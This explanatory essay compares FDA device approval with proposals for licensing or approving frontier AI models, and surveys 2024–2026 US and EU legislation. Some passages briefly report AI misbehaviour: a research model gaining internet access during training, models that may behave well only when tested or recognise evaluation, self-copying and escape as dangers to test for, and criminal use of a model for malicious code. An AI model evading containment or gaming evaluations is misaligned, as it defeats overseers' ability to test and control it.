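To illustrate the process, Stein and Dunlop imagine software that finds a vein in an image and guides a human or robotic arm to draw blood. They assume it belongs in Class III. The developers skip the animal tests because the software automates a familiar procedure. They ask the FDA to accept an observational study instead of a randomized trial, then test the software at 15 sites with 50 patients each. They aim to prove 98% accuracy and shorter waiting times. No patient suffers a significant adverse event. The FDA might still want more evidence or refer the decision to a committee of outside experts. Once the software is on sale, the FDA checks 1% of the patient data every six months. After a reported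 safety incident, it inspects the company's facilities and emails.

The following estimate of the trial's precision is not in the paper. If the software succeeds with 98% of the 750 patients, the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 750), or about half a percentage point. The 95% margin of error is about one point either way, so the true accuracy could be 97%. To show an accuracy of at least 98%, the developers would need a success rate of about 99% in the trial.

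A trial with no serious events could also still miss a serious risk. If each patient has a probability p of serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in 750 patients is (1 − p)^750, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.4%. The trial therefore can't rule out serious harm to one patient in 250, or 4,000 in a million. Differences between the 15 sites would make both results less certain. Post-market monitoring matters partly because it can reveal harms too rare to appear in a trial.

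Anyone can do this calculation because the software has one use, the trial covers a defined group of patients, and doctors can agree on whether the needle reached the vein. A foundation model might draft a contract for one user and help another write malicious code. It has no single success rate to estimate, and nobody has a list of its future uses to sample from.

### Moving the process to foundation models

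Stein and Dunlop nevertheless think that foundation models need oversight of similar strength. They consider these models at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. Their 16 recommendations cover a model's whole life, starting before training.

Developers would notify the regulator before large training runs, much as device makers consult the FDA before their trials. They would also document their models and training data. A register of AI chips, inspired by the identifiers on medical devices, would help the regulator detect undeclared training runs.

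Each model would have to pass an approval gate before release. The developer would submit its internal tests and third-party audits, and the regulator would need to protect the auditors' independence. The regulator could also ask for a "sandbox" test, a small release under real but controlled conditions. Until enough auditors and sandboxes exist, developers could give access only to a limited group, such as vetted researchers.

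A company that wanted to use an approved model in a high-risk setting would need a second approval from that sector's existing regulator. An energy regulator, for example, would decide whether a model could help run a critical energy system, but its review would be easier because the model had already passed the first one.

After release, developers and the companies that use their models would report incidents, including near misses. Any substantial change outside the developer's declared plans would trigger new checks. Companies would have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful, and the regulator could inspect their premises and demand evidence.

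Stein and Dunlop want this regulator to have a budget at least comparable to those of aviation or nuclear regulators, with large developers paying part of it through mandatory fees. Such fees covered about half of the FDA's $8 billion budget in 2023. Unlike the factories in Gujarat, companies that pay these fees can't choose a lenient examiner, but the regulator still depends on the industry for money.

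Stein and Dunlop argue that an approval gate works best once people can identify a risk but before it gets out of control. The main gate is therefore at the foundation model. After a developer releases the model, many other companies can build products on it, and each product may inherit its faults. Fixing a fault once, in the model, is easier than fixing it in every product, and a recall may not work once copies are in circulation.

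But many risks are hard to see at that point. Criminals have reportedly used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to write code for stealing personal information. The proposal gives no firm answer on whether this risk arose in training, when the model learned to program, or after release, when it accepted harmful requests. It also acknowledges that there are no agreed standards for a safe foundation model. The regulator would therefore rely at first on transparency requirements and exploratory evidence, and set pass marks later. In its early years, the approval process would resemble compulsory disclosure more than the FDA's review of a Class III device. The proposal also leaves open whether every foundation model should need approval.

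### Costs, blind spots and dependence on industry

Stein and Dunlop admit three limits of the FDA's system that an AI regulator could share. The first is cost. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, so equally strict rules for AI might leave the market to a few large companies. They suggest copying the European Medicines Agency, which offers small companies advice and lower fees. The approval rate for small companies' medicines rose from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2020, which they attribute partly to this support.

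The FDA also assesses a narrow range of risks. It checks whether a product safely does what its maker claims for the intended patients. Some medical algorithms have misjudged the needs of Black patients because they relied on past health spending, and a clinical trial may not reveal this kind of problem. Foundation models could also harm a whole society, for example through mass disinformation. The 2023 proposal includes impact assessments and a greater role for the public, but these would be additions to the FDA's methods.

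The third limit is reliance on industry expertise. In a new field, many of the people who understand a product work for the companies that make it. Stein and Dunlop write that about 25% of the FDA's advisory committee members had conflicts of interest "in the past five years", but the article they cite dates from 2008. They also describe how the consulting firm McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while drug companies paid it to help them sell opioids. For AI, they recommend building a pool of independent experts and publishing their financial interests.

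### How AI devices reach the market

The FDA itself rarely puts AI through the full process. According to a footnote in *Safe before sale*, only about 2% of stand-alone medical software is in Class III. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI devices have been in Class II, where the usual route is a "510(k)" notification, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, based on intended use, technology and performance tests. The FDA then clears the device without full approval. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take the "de novo" route instead.

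The number of authorized AI devices has grown quickly. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) reported 950 in August 2024 and over 1,250 in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service put the total at about 1,450 by June 2026, and *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives 1,600 for September. Although that title calls the devices approved, most were cleared as equivalent to an older device; the Congressional Research Service gives no exact share. Full approval requires the maker to develop clinical evidence, whereas clearance depends on the comparison with the older device. The total therefore does not show how many makers ran a trial like the one in the blood-drawing example.

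Equivalence can also weaken over time. Each device may match the one before it, yet the newest may be far from the use that the FDA first examined. Stein and Dunlop call this "predicate creep". Aviation has a similar problem with variants of older aircraft, such as the 737 MAX.

Software that keeps changing is another difficulty, because the FDA normally judges a device at a single point in time. Since 2022, US law has let makers submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes they expect to make and how they will assess each one. They can then make those changes without a new submission. The plan only helps with changes the maker can foresee.

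The maker's declared purpose determines whether the FDA reviews a product. The law excludes software for hospital administration and general wellness, for example. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature for wellness advice in 2024 and said the feature needed no prior submission. General-purpose chatbots also fall outside the FDA's review, although many people use them for mental health support. The maker of a product that can do almost anything can therefore easily avoid a rule based on intended use.

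### The FDA's 2026 consultation on generative AI

By August 2026 the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI. That month it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper's central concern, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, is that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. The blood-drawing software has such limits, but a medical chatbot could receive any question and answer it differently each time.

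The FDA suggests a "competency-based" assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes its two parts. Benchmarking would use standard tests to measure the device's clinical knowledge, analytical ability and safety. Clinical confirmation would check how the device performs with realistic cases. A maker could run it on past patients' data, let it work in the background without affecting care, or carry out a new study with patients. The required evidence could increase with the device's autonomy and the harm a wrong answer might cause.

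Examiners can reasonably expect a doctor who answers hard questions to know the easy ones, but an AI model may fail where no human would, which weakens the comparison with doctors. The FDA has also not settled how many cases a maker should test or which endpoints to use, the details that made the 750-patient calculation possible. Lenz objects that the paper does not explain how makers should develop the requirements behind their pass marks, a question that arguably should come first.

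The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after sale, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. The TEMPO pilot programme already goes further by letting companies collect real-world data without prior authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

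The FDA's approach differs from "Safe before sale" on where the main check belongs. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would require device makers to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. Model developers could voluntarily file information about their models, which device makers could then refer to with permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that filing would not authorize the model for any use in a device. The device maker would still have to prove safety, even if the model's developer withheld information or later updated the model. The FDA has asked for ideas on how device makers could detect such updates.

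None of this is binding. The FDA describes the paper as a basis for discussion, not as draft or final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of responses. Groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

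## Objections to approval, and audit and approval in legislation since 2024

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for the FDA's combination of compulsory testing and a veto. Under this system, companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than their own. They also try to stay on good terms with the regulator, since their future profits depend on getting the next product approved.

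Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, doubt that frontier AI yet meets the conditions that make pre-market approval work for drugs. A regulator needs a product it can define, a manageable number of known companies, tests that measure the risks, and a way to find out who is developing what.

### A product with no single use

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's methods suit finished applications best. Developers of foundation models rarely make claims specific enough to test, and the institute doubts that anyone could list such a model's possible harms in advance. The institute would still require developers to document their models and training data, so that regulators can assess products built on those models. For risks that spread across many products, it suggests learning from financial regulation, which deals with threats to a whole system.

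The institute also wants companies to prove that their products work. It argues that policymakers have focused on AI's dangers, and that without evidence of benefits nobody can judge whether those dangers are worth accepting.

Supporters of requiring approval for models themselves can reply that the approval need not cover every use. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Sam Altman proposed licensing models above a certain level of capability and testing them for specific dangers, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape. A regulator could test for a short list of such dangers and leave hiring tools and medical chatbots to other agencies. Rules for applications also leave gaps. Companies that build on a model often lack the expertise, money and confidential information to test it thoroughly, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. And when someone uses the model directly to write malicious code,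 there is no application for a regulator to approve.

The choice therefore depends on the harm. An application regulator can better judge whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice, while a model's ability to help build a weapon is best tested once, on the model itself. The AI Now Institute's objection still holds for dangers that nobody has thought of, because the short list can't cover them.

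### Harm before release

A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone if it goes unused, but a trained AI model is riskier to keep because someone could steal it or build a similar one. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval before a large training run, before some later modifications, or even before operating a large data centre.

An incident at OpenAI supports their concern. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A regulator that reviewed models only before release would have had no say. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet. It also requires reviews before staff can use a research model and again before release. These reviews resemble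 approval gates, except that OpenAI runs them itself.

The incident shows that containment can fail during research, but not that an outside regulator would have prevented it, since an official reviewing the training plan could have missed the same weakness.

Requiring approval earlier is the obvious remedy, but the regulator would have to know about the training run. Carpenter and Ezell note that frontier training needs so much computing power that data-centre operators may be able to spot undeclared runs. Spotting them will become harder if better algorithms let small teams train dangerous models cheaply.

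Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring, because Europe once had laxer rules than the United States but later tightened them. However, Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicine, because a model's risks can spread so widely.

### Tests that may not predict behaviour

Drug regulators know where to look for most problems. For example, researchers have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability from large trials. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of similar knowledge about catastrophic AI risks perhaps the most important obstacle to approval.

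Existing tests can mislead. A model may have seen the questions during training, or its training may have taught it to behave well only when tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Tests also cover only the scenarios that testers think of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US authorities ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

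A model can also change after approval. Users may train it further on new data or connect it to software that gives it new abilities, and the regulator must then decide whether it counts as a new product. Monitoring after sale would help, but the FDA's record on it is poor. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research.

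One reply is that better tests may come only after a regulator demands them. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. AI testers could also study a model's internal workings and try it in realistic settings, instead of relying only on its answers to test questions.

This is a good reason to start requiring tests, but a weaker reason to make approval depend on them immediately. Unreliable tests weaken audits too, but their errors matter more in approval decisions, because a dangerous model that passes gets an official endorsement and a harmless one that fails stays off the market.

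Checking the tests would also take many people. Carpenter and Ezell report that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and say they know of no comparable oversight of frontier AI developers.

### Delay and the advantage to large firms

In a critique for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organization, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson call an FDA for algorithms "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Research on drug regulation gives this view some support. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the tougher American trial rules of 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little improvement in their quality. But the number of new drugs also fell in Britain during the 1960s, so the American rules probably do not explain the whole decline.

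Delay can also save lives. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that thalidomide caused 17 abnormal births in the United States, where the FDA had delayed its approval. A fair assessment would count both the patients who waited for useful drugs and those who never took harmful ones. Nobody has made such an assessment for AI, where the benefits and harms of delay are much harder to estimate.

Approval could also entrench the largest companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the industry further. Even the AI Now Institute, which is sympathetic to the FDA's approach, calls the agency a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition.

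Exempting small developers would reduce the burden on them but would not fully answer the objection. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works partly because a few large companies dominate the regulated industry, which makes them easier to watch. If they are right, approval depends partly on the market concentration that critics fear.

### "Certified Safe": approval from training onwards

Salvador's report is the most detailed defence of approval for frontier AI. It takes most of its procedure from aircraft certification and applies it to any model whose planned training would use more than a set amount of computing power:

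1. Before training, the developer describes the model, its timetable and the capabilities it expects. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures and grants a "training authorization".
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a "certification basis". The regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
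3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the legal conditions of release, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

This design answers the objection about timing better than requiring approval at release does, because oversight begins before the model exists. It also answers part of the objection about large firms. In 2024 the most capable models cost over $100 million to train, so few developers would have crossed the threshold.

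*Certified Safe* offers more of a research programme than a solution to the other two objections. Someone would still have to write a complete list of requirements for a general-purpose model and invent a reliable experiment to test each one. The report lists both tasks among its five main challenges. The other three are unauthorized use (including inside the company), harm to American innovation, and the possibility that computing power is a poor measure of danger.

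Approval delays could be a serious problem. *Certified Safe* estimated that the computing power used for training had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that rate, a model held back for a year would reach the market with less than a quarter of the training compute of the newest models. If the newer models were also waiting for approval, users would have to do without them and could turn to unapproved foreign models instead.

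The report recommends delaying approval until there are better tests, agreed conditions for release and better ways to track computing power. It also calls for four other improvements by the time approval begins: stronger protection for whistleblowers, a more accurate way of selecting risky models, lower compliance costs, and secure handling of company secrets by the regulator.

Its case for copying aviation is less convincing. It calls the FAA's process "remarkably successful" because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the two 737 MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines.

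### What legislators took up

A power to block is weaker than pre-market approval, because it lets a product go on sale unless the government intervenes. If the regulator is overloaded, it would miss dangerous products under this system, whereas requiring approval would delay safe ones. The main American proposals of 2026 rely on a power to block. The EU requires an assessment before sale but usually lets the company do the assessment itself.

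| Measure | Who assesses, and when | Who bears the burden of proof | Who can stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Usually the developer, before sale; outside bodies for some products | Developer | National authorities can restrict or withdraw a product | Law since August 2024; main duties phased in later |
| House FRONTIER Act | An outside auditor every year; a licensed verifier also assesses the largest developers continuously | Commerce Secretary, to justify an order | Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent | Introduced in July 2026; in committee in September |
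| Senate draft | Still under negotiation in September 2026 | Developer, if asked to prove it took reasonable steps | Federal government, subject to a court challenge | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Government | A court, if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic promised changes |

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, the developer must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, which include risk management, documentation and human oversight. For most of the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, Article 43 lets the developer carry out the assessment itself, which amounts to a compulsory first-party audit. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need independent certification,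 such as many medical devices. Carpenter and Ezell cite the EU's assessments as an example of controlling market entry without FDA-style approval.

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Under separate rules for general-purpose models, developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but do not need the Commission's approval before release.

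In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of frontier models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the House draft would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which the head of one advocacy group called a "generational mistake".

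The sponsors turned the frontier-safety part into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both measured over three years, would have to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework, which would have to meet minimum federal requirements. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, but the developer would still choose the auditor and could pay for the work, an arrangement that led to many false reports in Gujarat.

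Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. The bill sets no numerical limit on these risks. Verifiers would have a reason to be strict, because they could lose their licence if a model they had verified proved inadequately protected. This would not apply if the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

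The verifier could not stop a release itself, but it would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. If the developer objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. These powers could have covered an incident like OpenAI's only if the government had learned of it and judged the risk imminent and catastrophic.

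The FRONTIER Act reverses the FDA's burden of proof, so a model could go on sale even if the evidence about its safety was inconclusive. The bill defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms made models below the threshold dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

American drug regulation also began without pre-market approval. Carpenter and Ezell describe how a 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, though companies did not have to submit evidence of safety before sale until 32 years later. They caution that regulation does not always grow stricter with time, so a power to block AI models would not necessarily lead to approval. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act other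 than its referral to two House committees in July.

Senate negotiators considered a broader duty for developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would put more of the burden on companies than the FRONTIER Act does. Senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

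On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for compulsory independent audits, more examination of models before release, and safety standards set by the government instead of by companies. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), did not ask for FDA-style approval. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported that the committee would not act before the November election.

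Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder for the government to intervene than the House bill would. Politico published the confidential draft in October, and The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes its main terms. The House bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue an order and defend it afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to first convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.
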